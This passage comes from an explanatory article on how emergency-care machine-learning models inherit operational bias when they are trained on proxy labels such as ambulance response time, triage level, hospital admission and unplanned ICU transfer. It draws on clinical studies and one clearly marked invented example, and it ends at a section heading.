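The time a crew takes to get from the building's entrance to the patient's floor has little to do with the patient's condition. *Cardiac Arrest Occurring in High-Rise Buildings*, a review of earlier research, reports that crews generally cannot stop a lift from halting at other floors and that some lifts are too small for a stretcher. *Effect of the Floor Level* cites studies that found longer delays in reaching patients three or more floors up. Many services record response time only until the ambulance arrives at the scene, which excludes these delays. This makes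 response time a worse measure of service but a better label for urgency, because the patient's floor does not affect it.

### Ambulances held at hospitals

A crew cannot leave for the next call until a hospital has taken over its patient. Australians call the wait at the hospital *ramping*. In the Victorian data, the median time from arrival to handover was 31 minutes, and one handover in ten took more than 91 minutes. Tanveer and colleagues put the total at 1,491,127 hours, or about 96 ten-hour ambulance shifts for every day of the study. They count all of this time as lost, including the time any handover needs, so better-run hospitals could have recovered only part of it.

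The hours lost rose by 57% between 2020 and 2022, while the number of patients taken to emergency departments fell by 3.7%. Pandemic conditions may explain part of the rise. Handovers also took longer when the receiving hospital was congested. The median was 23.6 minutes when no other ambulance had arrived there in the previous hour and 45.2 minutes when ten or more had.

The Victorian study does not measure how much longer the next caller waited as a result. Paramedics in *Exploring paramedic perspectives on emergency medical service (EMS) delivery in Alberta* attributed slow responses to handover delays, a lack of resources, calls about minor problems and the difficulties of rural areas. *Patterns in California Ambulance Patient Offload Times* cites several studies linking handover delays to slower responses nearby.

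*The Association Between Access Block And Ambulance Ramping* (Yoon, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) uses hourly data from Queensland and reports that response time equals 0.45 times the time patients spend on the stretcher at the hospital. This is weaker evidence of a link than it looks, because the paper forces the fitted line through zero. Such a line slopes upwards whenever both quantities are positive, even if they are unrelated.

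*Using machine learning to assess the extent of busy ambulances* (Næss, Krüger and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence. It covers 216,787 acute incidents in Central Norway from 2013 to 2022. For each incident, the researchers estimated which ambulances would normally have responded, and from that the probability that the likely responder was busy. Among incidents in the same neighbourhood and year, each rise of 10 percentage points in that probability was associated with a delay of 0.60 minutes (0.81 in rural areas and 0.30 in urban ones). Busy ambulances added about 1.6 minutes to the average response time of 15.8 minutes.

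The researchers also checked whether the kinds of incident differed when ambulances were busy, and found no substantial association. As far as these data show, callers were no less ill at busy times. The number of free ambulances is an operational factor because it changed the response time while the target stayed the same.

In Stockholm, the effect of a busy hour on response time depended on the call's priority. Hill, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding EMS response times*, modelled 817,148 ambulance missions from 2017 to 2022. In hours with more missions, their model predicted shorter responses to the most urgent calls and longer responses to those one level down. They suggest that more crews are already driving to less urgent patients in those hours, and that dispatchers divert them to the most urgent calls. Responses in central Stockholm were also quicker than elsewhere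 for high-priority calls but slower for some low-priority calls. A developer therefore couldn't correct the label by subtracting an average delay for each district or hour, because the delay differs with urgency.

### An invented example: town and country

Suppose ambulances reach urgent calls in 6 minutes in town and 12 in the country, and other calls in 15 minutes in town and 25 in the country. In both areas, 30% of calls are urgent, and 80% of all calls come from town. These numbers are invented. A developer labels a call urgent if an ambulance reached it within 10 minutes.

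Out of 1,000 calls, the label is correct for all 240 urgent calls from town. It is also correct for all 700 non-urgent calls, since none of them had an ambulance within 10 minutes. But it marks all 60 urgent calls from the country as non-urgent. The label still agrees with true urgency for 94% of calls, mainly because few calls come from the country. If half of all calls came from there, agreement would fall to 85%.

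Suppose the developer trains a model on this label, and the symptoms perfectly reveal whether a call is urgent. The table shows what happens with and without the postcode.

| Features | AUROC on the label | AUROC for true urgency | Predicted chance for an urgent country call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode only | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0% |
| Symptoms and postcode | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0% |
| Symptoms only | 0.96 | 1.00 | 80% |

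Given both symptoms and postcode, the model learns that a call is urgent if the symptoms are serious and the caller lives in town. It gives a heart attack in the country the same score as a sprained ankle. Without the postcode, it can only learn that 80% of calls with serious symptoms got an ambulance within 10 minutes, so it gives all of those calls the same score and ranks every call correctly. A developer who tests against the label would keep the postcode, because removing it lowers accuracy from 1.00 to 0.96. Even a test against true urgency might not reveal the problem, because the model with the postcode has an AUROC of 0.90, which is usually considered very good.

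Removing the postcode works in the invented example only because no other feature reveals where the caller lives. Moving the cutoff to 13 minutes would also work, but only because every call of a given type takes exactly the same time. In Central Norway, the median response to an acute incident was 10.0 minutes in urban areas and 14.8 in rural ones, and one rural response in ten took more than 33 minutes. If only calls reached within ten minutes were labeled urgent, about half the urban incidents and well over half the rural ones would be labeled not urgent, although dispatchers had classed them all as acute. A cutoff long enough to include the rural incidents would label many minor urban calls urgent.

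### How the dispatcher's code gets into the label

Of the factors that Hill and colleagues examined, the dispatcher's priority level predicted response time most strongly. The label is therefore circular, because dispatchers judge how urgent a call is, their judgement determines how soon an ambulance comes, and the developer treats the ambulance's speed as evidence of urgency. A model trained on response times largely learns to reproduce the dispatcher's code, mixed with the effects of distance and traffic.

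A model trained on response times learns dispatchers' consistent mistakes, while random errors in the priority codes largely average out. For example, some callers might describe a heart attack as indigestion, and dispatchers might regularly give these calls a low priority. The ambulances would arrive late, the calls would be labeled as not urgent, and the model would learn to associate "indigestion" in the notes with low urgency. If dispatchers then followed the model, the next year's slow responses would seem to confirm its predictions.

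Response time contains some information beyond the priority code. Within Stockholm's top priority, the predicted response was about 15 minutes for cardiac arrest or unconsciousness and over 30 minutes for abdominal pain or minor injuries. Some of that difference may reflect finer judgements of urgency. But calls about abdominal pain also take longer to handle, and a longer call doesn't mean that the patient's need is less urgent.

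Copying the dispatchers' priority code matters more if the code is a poor measure of urgency. *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting* (Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues, 2019) compared dispatchers' codes with patients' later outcomes in Uppsala, Sweden. The full study covered 38,203 adults whom ambulances took to an emergency department from 2016 to 2018. In the 2018 data, the codes had an AUROC of 0.66 for death within two days, 0.57 for critical care (intensive care or death in hospital) and 0.51 for admission, which is barely better than chance. At every priority level, about half of the patients were admitted.

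These figures make the codes look worse than they are, because dispatchers are judging who needs an ambulance quickly, not who will need a hospital bed. The study gives the example of a severe allergic reaction, which needs a very fast response but often little hospital care once the crew has treated it. Another patient may need admission but come to no harm from an hour's wait.

### Waiting time before a doctor is seen

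Emergency departments also take the sickest patients first, using a triage level that staff assign on arrival, so a short wait for a doctor looks like a sign of urgency. But the wait also depends on how many doctors are on duty and how many other patients are there. A man with a broken wrist who arrives at four in the morning might see a doctor in ten minutes because nobody else is there, while a woman with appendicitis who arrives at seven in the evening might wait two hours. The label "seen within 30 minutes" would wrongly mark him as urgent and her as not urgent. In the town-and-country example, the label only missed urgent cases, but here it can also make minor cases look urgent when the waiting room is empty.

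The closest evidence concerns the wait to get off the ambulance stretcher, which comes earlier in the visit. In Victoria, paramedics assign patients a new priority for the journey to hospital. The median handover took 21.9 minutes for patients in the most urgent group, and 33.0, 27.4 and 36.5 minutes for the next three. A short wait is therefore some evidence that a patient was in the top group, but waits are almost no help in ranking the rest by urgency. In Queensland, the most urgent of the five triage groups also generally got off the stretcher fastest, but the middle group had the longest delays.

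Such a label can also change meaning over time. Yoon and colleagues report that 74% of patients in Queensland's two highest ambulance priorities were off the stretcher within 30 minutes in 2018 and 2019, compared with 57% in 2022, when waits for inpatient beds had also grown. A developer who labeled patients as urgent if they were off the stretcher within 30 minutes would conclude that a smaller share of these patients were urgent in 2022.

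A better label might record which of two patients the staff took first when both were waiting. Both faced the same crowding and number of doctors, so those conditions would largely cancel out. The label would still reflect the staff's judgement, including any consistent mistakes.

### Models trained on clinical outcomes

Most models for emergency calls and ambulances predict outcomes that crews or hospitals record later. *A Machine Learning Trauma Triage Model for Critical Care Transport* (Weidman, Malakouti and colleagues, 2025) uses monitor signals from 2,809 patients to predict whether the crew will give a time-critical, lifesaving treatment, such as a blood transfusion or help with the airway. *Predicting Critical Outcomes in Suspected Cardiopulmonary Emergencies Using Dispatch Narratives* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) predicts critical outcomes from the notes that dispatchers type.

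The Uppsala researchers began with hospital outcomes. Their 2019 model averaged the predicted chances of admission, critical care and death within two days. They argued that a bias in one outcome, such as a hospital's admission habits, is less likely to affect all three. This is reasonable if the biases have different causes, but averaging would not help much if a full hospital turned patients away from both its wards and its intensive care unit.

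The model ranked patients better than the dispatchers' codes did for all three outcomes, but it was no better at finding those who needed treatment from the crew. Of the patients the model would have given the lowest priority, 75% had received some intervention from the ambulance crew, compared with about 60% of those the dispatchers had given it. When the researchers added data from the ambulance, the time between call and dispatch was among the 15 most useful inputs. A model that uses response time as an input can therefore pick up the dispatcher's judgement, even when its label is a hospital outcome.

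For their next model they chose labels closer to the need for an ambulance, and they tested it in a randomised trial. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, report the results. The model uses the answers and notes from the call, along with the patient's age and sex and the call's type, location and time. It predicts four outcomes and combines them with these weights:

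| Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|
| The crew's first assessment finds a problem with airway, breathing, circulation or consciousness | 4 |
| The crew drives to hospital with lights and sirens | 2 |
| The crew gives treatment or alerts the hospital in advance | 1 |
| The patient enters hospital within 72 hours or dies within 30 days | 1 |

Hospital admission thus shares an eighth of the total weight with death, which limits how much a shortage of beds can distort the score.

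The trial ran at two Swedish dispatch centres from 2021 to 2024. It covered situations in which one ambulance had become free and at least two adults with low-priority calls were waiting. In a random half of these, the dispatcher saw which patient the model rated as the highest risk, but could still choose another. The outcome was whether the ambulance went first to the patient with the highest National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which is calculated from crews' first measurements of vital signs. It did so in 68.3% of situations with the model's advice and 62.5% of those without it. Choosing at random would have achieved 55.7%.

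The improvement is promising but uncertain, because the trial ended with 1,245 situations instead of the planned 1,500 and the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). The researchers say that changing the random seed used to fill in missing vital signs could make it non-significant. Dispatchers followed the advice 81% of the time. If they had always followed it, the ambulance would have gone to the patient with the highest score in an estimated 72.2% of situations.

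Spangler and his co-authors chose NEWS because they could not assume that their four labels perfectly captured the need for an ambulance. NEWS measures the patient's condition when the crew arrives, before any of the treatment or hospital decisions in the labels, so it is a much better test than more labels of the same kind would have been. It is not fully independent, though, because the researchers had set the weights to make the score behave like NEWS. The crew's first assessment, which has the largest weight, also reflects much of the same information as the vital signs.

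The trial provides little evidence on whether the model scores remote patients fairly. The model uses the call's location as an input, and some of the labels could vary with distance, since a crew on a long drive has more time to give treatment. But dispatchers excluded situations in which the patients' locations affected whom to help first. The researchers checked whether the score missed risks associated with age, sex or type of complaint, but do not report a similar check for urban and rural patients.

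## Triage level and hospital admission as labels for acuity

When patients arrive at an emergency department, a triage nurse decides how soon each of them needs care. The target is *acuity*, how much danger a delay would put the patient in. Hospital records contain two convenient proxies for it: the level the nurse assigned, and the later decision to admit the patient or send them home. Both are better labels than waiting time because they come from trained staff who have assessed the patient, but both also depend on how the department and the hospital work.

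### Resources in the Emergency Severity Index

The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) reports that 94% of American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which has five levels. The handbook tells the nurse to ask four questions in order.

Triage levels 1 and 2 are based on judgements of danger. Patients are level 1 if they need an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing, and otherwise level 2 if they are at high risk of getting worse, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress.

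The third question is how many types of resource the department will use before it can decide where the patient goes next. All blood and urine tests together count as one resource, and all X-rays as another. A drip, an injected drug, a specialist's visit and stitches also count, but tablets, crutches and tests done at the bedside do not. Finally, the nurse checks the heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen level, and considers a more urgent level if any is abnormal.

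| Level | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs a lifesaving intervention now | Cardiac arrest |
| 2 | High risk, new confusion, or severe pain or distress | Chest pain that suggests a heart attack |
| 3 | Stable, two or more resources | Pain in the lower right abdomen that calls for blood tests, a drip and a scan |
| 4 | Stable, one resource | Sore throat that calls for a culture |
| 5 | Stable, no resources | Lost inhaler |

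The number of resources is some evidence of danger, because doctors investigate worrying symptoms more thoroughly. But a cut hand that needs an X-ray and stitches also uses two resources, so it gets the same level as a possible appendicitis. A model trained to reproduce the levels therefore learns what nurses expect doctors to order as well as what nurses consider dangerous. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5,315,176 adult visits and found that 82% were at levels 3 to 5, where the level depends on the resource count.

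The same patient can get different triage levels in different departments, although the handbook says that a patient should need the same general resources in any of them. In the handbook's sore throat example, the patient is at level 5 in departments that do not routinely take throat cultures, according to a footnote. Under the rule about bedside tests, a patient who needs a single blood test is at level 4 if the sample goes to the laboratory, and at level 5 if the department has a bedside analyser. A model that receives the hospital's name would learn to rate the same complaint as more urgent at one hospital than at another.

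The Emergency Nurses Association also reports that nurses in crowded departments have tended to assign levels based on bed availability, and that colleagues sometimes press them to downgrade patients. The 2023 version dropped two questions about high-risk patients, partly to discourage this.

### How often nurses assign the wrong level

Sax and colleagues studied 21 hospitals in northern California from 2016 to 2020, when nurses used the previous version of the index. They had no direct measure of acuity, so they built a reference standard from what happened to each patient afterwards. A panel of five emergency physicians and three nurses ranked treatments and events by how critical they were, and a program combined these ranks with a count of the resources used.

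By this standard, nurses assigned the wrong level in 32.2% of visits. The level was too urgent (*overtriage*) in 28.9% and not urgent enough (*undertriage*) in 3.3%. Among patients who later had one of the two most critical classes of intervention, nurses had put only 65.9% at level 1 or 2. The rate of undertriage varied threefold between hospitals and was 18.5% higher for Black patients than for White patients after adjustment for other characteristics. A model trained on the nurses' levels could learn that pattern.

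However, the reference standard is itself partly operational. It classifies a level 2 patient as overtriaged if they used fewer than two resources, although the handbook assigns level 2 based on danger alone. The records also did not list stitches consistently, so the program did not count them. The patient with the cut hand, whom the nurse had correctly put at level 3, would therefore be recorded as using one resource and classified as overtriaged. The figure of 28.9% thus probably overstates how often nurses exaggerated the danger. The panel members agreed with the program on 96% of 200 randomly chosen records, but they had written its definitions.

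The speed of treatment also affects whether a triage level counts as correct. In *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025) applied the same rules to 5,929 patients with one of three dangerous diagnoses, mostly a severe type of heart attack. The rules classed 2,175 of them (36.7%) as undertriaged, but more than 900 of these were at level 2. A heart-attack patient at level 2 counted as undertriaged if he reached the catheterisation laboratory, where doctors reopen blocked arteries, within an hour of arrival. If a busy laboratory had delayed him by twenty minutes, the same level could have counted as correct.

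Undertriage can still delay care. Among patients with a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, doctors ordered a chest scan 8.9 minutes later for those the rules classed as undertriaged. A model that copied the nurses' mistakes could cause similar delays.

### What moves the decision to admit

Admission can misrepresent acuity, even though it is an event and so looks more objective than a triage level, which is an estimate. As with the ambulance patients in Uppsala, needing a hospital bed is different from needing urgent care. According to the handbook, level 1 patients with low blood sugar or a drug overdose may go home after treatment.

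Admission also depends on local policy. The average admission rate was 12.3% at the 21 Californian hospitals and 31.3% at a Mayo Clinic hospital in Phoenix, Arizona, studied in *Does Provider Identity at Triage Improve Machine Learning Prediction of Hospital Admission?* (Brown, Marostica and Martini, 2026). Differences between their patients may explain much of the gap, but the Phoenix figure also includes people kept for observation, and counting them as admitted is a choice. Brown and colleagues also cite work by Dean and colleagues, who found that doctors in a single department varied by a factor of two in how often they admitted patients with pneumonia.

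Crowding appears to affect both labels. In *The effects of emergency department crowding on triage and hospital admission decisions*, Chen, Linthicum and colleagues (2020) examined 65,065 visits to an academic hospital in the south-eastern United States. They illustrate their results with white women aged 18 to 40 who had abdominal pain. The predicted chance that a nurse would assign them level 1 or 2 was about 50% higher with 70 patients in the department than with 25. For those at level 3, the chance of admission was about 25% higher with 75 patients than with 25. They suggest that staff under pressure choose whatever seems safest for the individual patient.

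The study controlled for age and main complaint but not for vital signs, so sicker patients at busy times could explain part of the effect. But the admission analysis may understate the effect on admission, because it compared patients at the same triage level. If crowding leads nurses to assign more urgent levels, the level 3 patients at busy times may be less ill than those at quiet times.

The direction of the effect may vary between hospitals. According to the handbook, crowding leads nurses to downgrade patients, but Chen and colleagues found the opposite. They also cite Australian work by Richardson that found no link between crowding and triage level, though it only compared busy days with quieter ones. A developer would therefore have to estimate the effect at each hospital rather than use a correction from another.

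There is less evidence about free ward beds, the most obvious operational factor. Chen and colleagues counted the admitted patients still waiting in the emergency department for a bed. Adding this count to a model that already included the total number of patients did not improve the model, but the count is only an indirect sign of how full the wards are.

### Whether the clinician's identity improves the prediction

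If clinicians have different thresholds for admitting patients, knowing who saw a patient should help predict admission. Brown and colleagues tested this with ten types of model, trained on 186,094 visits from 2020 to 2023 and evaluated on 58,151 visits in 2024. Each model received 23 facts available at triage, with or without the identity of the clinician. The clinician was the first emergency doctor or other practitioner assigned to the patient, not the triage nurse.

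Among the 44 clinicians with at least 1,000 visits, admission rates ranged from 24.3% to 39.9%. Adding the clinician's identity changed the AUROC by no more than 0.003 in any model, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The best model's AUROC rose from 0.8906 to 0.8911. A model that used only the clinician's identity had an AUROC of 0.535. The researchers conclude that admission rates differed because the clinicians saw different patients.

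A clear improvement would have shown that admission depends on something related to the clinician that the triage data don't record. This could be the clinician's threshold for admitting patients, which would make the label partly operational, or it could be unrecorded illness, if the sickest patients tend to go to particular clinicians. Randomly assigning patients to clinicians would distinguish the two.

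The null result is weaker evidence than it seems, because AUROC barely responds to differences of this size. The clinicians' admission rates had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. Even if all of that spread came from their own habits and the department assigned patients at random, a rough calculation suggests that identity alone would have an AUROC of only about 0.55, and that adding it to a model at 0.89 would gain only 0.001 or 0.002, which the study could not reliably detect. Brown and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.059 between the clinicians' admission rates and the errors of the model without identity, which they consider negligible. But individual admissions are so hard to predict that this correlation could reach only about 0.10 even if differences between patients explained none of the spread in admission rates.

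The explanation that clinicians see different patients also fits poorly with another of the paper's explanations, that patients may be assigned to clinicians largely at random with respect to unmeasured acuity. If assignment were completely random, clinicians with thousands of visits would have similar patients, and most of the spread would have to come from the clinicians' habits.

The study does support leaving the clinician's identity out of the model, since the model was almost as accurate without it. If nothing else in the data reveals the clinician, differences between clinicians' thresholds then act as random noise and average out. But the result doesn't rule out effects of crowding or hospital policy on the labels. All the clinicians worked in the same department, so a factor that affected them all equally would not show up as a difference between them.

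### Models trained on later clinical outcomes

Other developers have trained triage models on what happens to patients later. The best-known example is e-triage, which Levin and colleagues developed from 172,726 adult visits. Hamilton, Strauss and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning and artificial intelligence*, a review that Levin co-wrote, explain how it works. It predicts three outcomes separately:

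- critical care, meaning death in hospital or direct admission to intensive care
- an emergency procedure, meaning surgery within 12 hours of arrival
- admission to a ward or transfer to another hospital

The system then converts the probabilities into five levels. For example, a patient with more than a 15% chance of critical care or an emergency procedure goes to level 1. Patients rated more urgent by e-triage than by the nurses were five times as likely to have one of these two outcomes and twice as likely to be admitted.

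The three e-triage labels do not include the nurse's forecast of resources, which is an advantage over copying the ESI. Keeping the outcomes separate also means that ordinary admission, which depends heavily on local policy, need not affect who reaches level 1. But admission is still one of the labels, and the other two depend partly on intensive-care beds and operating theatres. Treatment also affects all three labels, which are negative for a patient whom staff save by acting quickly and then send home. The comparison with nurses favours e-triage because it scores both on outcomes that the model learned to predict but the nurses were not trying to predict.

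In *Emergency department triage prediction of clinical outcomes using machine learning models*, Raita, Goto and colleagues (2019) also trained models on clinical outcomes and compared them with the ESI. Their data came from a national survey of emergency visits from 2007 to 2015. Data from many hospitals can average out one hospital's practices, as long as the features do not reveal which hospital a patient attended.

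### Planning beds and ranking patients

Whether admission is a good label depends on what the prediction is for. A bed manager wants to know how many patients will need a ward bed tonight, so admission is the target itself. If thirty patients each have a 20% chance of admission, the manager should expect to need about six beds. Each admission takes up a bed, whether it results from illness, a cautious doctor or a crowded department. For a triage nurse who wants to know which patient is in most danger, admission is only a proxy.

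Planning beds and ranking patients by danger call for different features. *Explainable Machine Learning for Predicting Hospital Admission at Emergency Department Triage* (Dave, Robert and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built to help two Montreal hospitals plan for admissions. The model uses the hospital site, the hour and the number of arrivals in the past hour, along with clinical facts, and has an AUROC of 0.86. These operational features belong in a model for planning beds, but they could introduce the effects that Chen and colleagues measured if the model were used to rank patients by danger.

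Missing outcomes also have different consequences for a model of admission than for a model of danger. Dave and colleagues excluded 53,194 visits in which the patient left without being seen, because nobody knows whether a doctor would have admitted them. A bed manager who applied the admission model to everyone at triage might reserve some beds for people who then go home, which is a minor problem. In a model of danger, the same exclusion could hide seriously ill people who gave up waiting.

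A small Israeli model shows how far the two uses can diverge. In *Development of a Triage-Level Predictive Model for Hospitalization in the Emergency Department*, Trotzky, Preisler and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula to data from 879 patients who visited a Tel Aviv hospital in 2018. On a weekday outside autumn, the formula gives a patient with none of its risk factors a 10% chance of admission, and a patient whose only risk factor is cancer a 16% chance. On an autumn weekend, the patient with no risk factors has a 23% chance. If the pattern is real, the hospital should keep more beds free on autumn weekends, although the estimate comes from a single autumn.

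Patients who are waiting together share the same date, so it does not change their order. But if the department gave priority to everyone above 20%, the patient without risk factors would qualify on an autumn weekend, while the patient with cancer would not qualify on a Tuesday in March.

Even a perfect prediction of admission could put waiting patients in the wrong order. An 85-year-old who has bruised a hip and cannot manage at home alone will almost certainly need a bed, while a young man with diabetes whose blood sugar is dangerously low will probably go home after an injection of glucose. The model would rank the 85-year-old first, although the young man could die if he had to wait.

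## Intensive-care admission and length of stay as labels for severity

Some patients on ordinary hospital wards become dangerously ill within hours, and hospitals use *deterioration models* to warn staff in advance. The target is severity, meaning how close a patient is to organ failure or death. Hospital records do not contain severity, but they do record transfers to an intensive care unit (ICU), which has more nurses and equipment per patient, so developers often use unplanned ICU transfer as the label. Length of stay is another convenient proxy because sicker patients tend to take longer to recover, but both measures also depend on whether beds are free.

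### A model trained on unplanned transfers

Jalali, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Clinical Deterioration in Hospitals*, built one such model from about 200,000 admissions to three hospitals. Their label was a patient's first unplanned transfer from a ward to intensive care, which they call a proxy for deterioration. They did not count transfers to intensive care at the start of a stay or from an operating or recovery room, since these are often routine. About 1% of admissions had the label.

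Whenever new data arrived for a patient, the program recalculated several hundred features, including vital signs, laboratory results and medications, but also the patient's ward and how often staff had taken each measurement. The model then estimated the chance that the admission would include an unplanned transfer. If the estimate crossed a threshold, the system could alert staff.

The models were evaluated on how well they predicted transfers, not severity. Their AUROCs were above 0.85, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for the hospitals' existing rule-based alerts. With the threshold set so that 75% of patients who were not transferred triggered no alert, the models caught about 80 to 85% of transfers.

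Some of the features could reveal operating conditions. Nurses take a patient's blood pressure more often when they are worried about the patient, but also when they have fewer patients. Jalali and colleagues trained a separate model for each hospital, so no model could use the hospital's name. But each model still learned its own hospital's usual supply of beds, so the same score could mean a sicker patient at a hospital where beds are scarce. The researchers hope that alerts will prevent transfers, but a full ICU also prevents them, so a fall in transfers would be weak evidence that the alerts had worked.

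*Predicting out of intensive care unit cardiopulmonary arrest or death* justifies the label in a common way, by arguing that transferred patients were in critical condition and would probably have had a cardiac arrest or died without the transfer. That may be true of many of them, but the argument doesn't cover patients who needed a bed and did not get one. Harris, Singer and colleagues (2018), in *Impact on mortality of prompt admission to critical care*, followed 12,380 ward patients in 48 British hospitals whom intensive-care staff had assessed for possible admission. Nearly half of those who died within a week did so on the ward, without reaching intensive care. A label that counts only transfers would mark them as not having deteriorated.

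Many developers add cardiac arrest or death to the label for this reason, but most positive cases are still transfers. In *Prospective, multicenter validation of the deep learning-based cardiac arrest risk management system*, which covered 55,083 patients in South Korea, unplanned transfers were about seven times as common as cardiac arrests. The transfer label is also still used in emergency medicine. *Benchmarking Early Deterioration Prediction Across Hospital-Rich and MCI-Like Emergency Triage* (Solaiman, Sebastian and Tobden, 2026) uses transfer within 24 hours as a secondary outcome and attributes it to "acute physiological instability", without mentioning beds.

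### How far free beds move the label

The British data show the effect of bed availability most clearly, because Harris and colleagues recorded how ill the patients were, what the assessor recommended and how many beds were free at the time.

| | No free bed | One free bed | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients assessed | 988 | 1,353 | 10,039 |
| Average physiology score (higher is sicker) | 15.2 | 15.1 | 15.2 |
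| Assessor recommended critical care | 35.8% | 34.8% | 37.2% |
| Admitted to critical care | 25.0% | 31.4% | 37.6% |
| Died without critical care | 9.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% |

Patients were equally ill by this score whether or not a bed was free, and the assessors recommended critical care about equally often. But the admission rate was a third lower when no bed was free.

In *ICU Admission Control*, Kim, Chan and colleagues (2015) studied 70,133 episodes of medical patients who came through the emergency department at 15 California hospitals. They called an ICU busy if its occupancy was above the 95th percentile for that unit. Patients were 53% less likely to be admitted to the ICU when it was busy. The paper's summary figures imply raw admission rates of about 4% at busy times and 10% at other times.

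A later analysis of the same episodes found a much smaller effect. It counted a unit as congested when more than 90% of its beds were full, as they were for a third of patients. Patients eligible for intensive care were only 9% less likely to be admitted at those times. The two results are compatible if staff ration mainly the last few beds. Kim and colleagues also found a much smaller effect, or none for some groups of patients, when they lowered their cutoff to the 90th percentile or below.

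*Associations of ICU capacity strain with disposition and outcomes of patients* (Anesi, Liu and colleagues, 2018) examined 3,067 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, who did not need life support when they were admitted to three Pennsylvania hospitals. The odds of admission to intensive care fell by 13% (95% interval 4% to 21%) for every 10-point rise in ICU occupancy. A HealthManagement.org report, *High ICU occupancy influences patient disposition from the ED*, quotes the researchers as saying that many such admissions "may be highly discretionary".

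Not all admission decisions depend on bed availability in this way. *Likelihood of admission to hospital from the emergency department* found no significant fall in hospital admissions as beds filled up at two Swedish hospitals.

### When effects of this size matter

At a single hospital, the number of free beds changes from hour to hour. If the features do not track bed availability, its effect mostly averages out. Lasting or regular differences in availability do more harm because a model can learn them. Harris and colleagues found that bed shortages varied by time of day, day of the week and season, so a model given the date and time could learn part of the pattern. A model trained on several hospitals could learn which of them are usually full.

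If the features do reveal bed availability, the size of the effect determines which patients the model can rank in the wrong order. A 9% reduction can reverse the order of two patients only if their risks are within about 10% of each other, and misordering them does little harm. A 53% reduction can rank a patient below someone with only half the risk.

If the 13% reduction in odds applies at every level of occupancy, the odds of admission are about a third lower at a unit that is 95% full than at one that is 65% full. A patient with a 40% chance of admission at the emptier unit would have about a 31% chance at the fuller one. That difference could easily determine whether the patient's score crosses an alert threshold.

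A full unit probably distorts the admission label most for borderline patients. Doctors told Kim and colleagues that a full unit rarely keeps out a patient who is at high risk of death and could benefit from intensive care, although the admission rate fell at every level of the severity score they used. A warning is also most likely to change the decision for borderline patients, so average accuracy understates the problem.

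A full ICU can also increase later transfers. Kim and colleagues estimated that sending a patient straight from the emergency department to intensive care reduced the chance of a later transfer from a lower-level unit by 77%. When the ICU is full, a patient who would have gone straight there may go to a ward instead and move once a bed becomes free. Under Jalali's label, this move would count as deterioration even if the patient had been equally ill all along, so scarce beds do not always make the label too low.

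### Bed availability as an instrument

Comparing patients who arrive when intensive-care beds are free with those who arrive when the unit is full is somewhat like an experiment that randomly makes some patients more likely to get a bed. Economists use the term *instrument* for a source of variation that changes the treatment people receive but has no other connection with their outcome. The number of free beds is a plausible instrument because it depends on when other patients happened to arrive, recover or die.

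In *Analysis of Benefit of Intensive Care Unit Transfer for Deteriorating Ward Patients*, Grieve, O’Neill and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to 13,011 patients from the same British research project. They formed 4,596 pairs of similar patients, one assessed when many intensive-care beds were free (typically seven) and the other when few were (typically two). Staff transferred 43.4% of the first group and 33.1% of the second. Average NEWS scores were almost equal, at 6.2 and 6.3. The first group included slightly more patients close to cardiac arrest (5.1% against 3.6%), but this difference is too small to explain the 10-point gap in transfer rates.

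This gap measures how much capacity affects the label. If having more free beds never makes a patient less likely to be admitted, the gap also means that about one patient in ten went to intensive care because more beds were free. Grieve and colleagues call patients whose admission depends on bed availability *marginal*.

Researchers can also use an instrument to estimate how admission affects marginal patients. The simplest method divides the change in the outcome by the change in admissions. In the data of Harris and colleagues, when at least two beds were free, 21.2% of patients reached critical care within four hours and 30.0% died within 90 days. When no bed was free, 8.8% reached critical care within four hours and 31.6% died within 90 days. If beds affected mortality only through prompt admission, 12.4 more prompt admissions per hundred patients prevented 1.6 deaths, or about 13 deaths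 per hundred extra prompt admissions. The researchers' own model, which also adjusted for differences between patients, gave an estimate of 7.4 deaths prevented per hundred, which was not statistically significant.

Without an instrument, intensive care can look harmful because doctors send the sickest patients there. In an ordinary regression on Grieve's matched sample, 28-day mortality was 7.4 percentage points higher for transferred patients than for the others. The analysis with the instrument estimated that it was 4.9 points lower, but the 95% interval ran from 26.4 points lower to 16.6 points higher. Kennedy, Harris and Keele (2017), in *Survivor-complier effects in the presence of selection on treatment*, examined whether waiting less than four hours helped patients who would have been admitted anyway. Using fewer assumptions, they could not rule out any effect at all. The evidence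 on how beds affect admission is therefore much clearer than the evidence on how admission affects survival.

Crowding can invalidate the mortality estimate if it harms patients in other ways. Staff in a full ICU may have less time for each patient, and the wards may be overstretched too. Kim and colleagues criticise earlier studies for ignoring this, and they controlled for how full each unit was during the patient's stay. Among patients with COVID-19 who were already in intensive care, *The association between mechanical ventilator compatible bed occupancy and mortality risk* found 23% higher odds of death when at least 85% of ventilator beds were full than when 45 to 85% were. Crowding may have worsened their care, but hospitals short of beds may also have admitted only sicker patients. The study adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and existing illnesses, but not for how ill patients were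 on arrival.

Harris and colleagues reply that crowding inside the ICU could not have harmed the two thirds of their patients who never went there. This is true, but crowding on the wards could have harmed them. In Pennsylvania, sepsis patients sent to a ward were more likely to die when the ICU was fuller. Either these patients would have done better in intensive care, or the patients sent to wards were sicker when the ICU was full.

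A developer who only wants to know how much bed availability affects the label does not need to settle this question, as long as patients assessed when the unit was full were as ill as those assessed when it was quiet. Crowding could have made ward patients sicker before they were assessed, but the two groups' almost identical physiology scores are evidence against this.

### Standardising to fixed capacity

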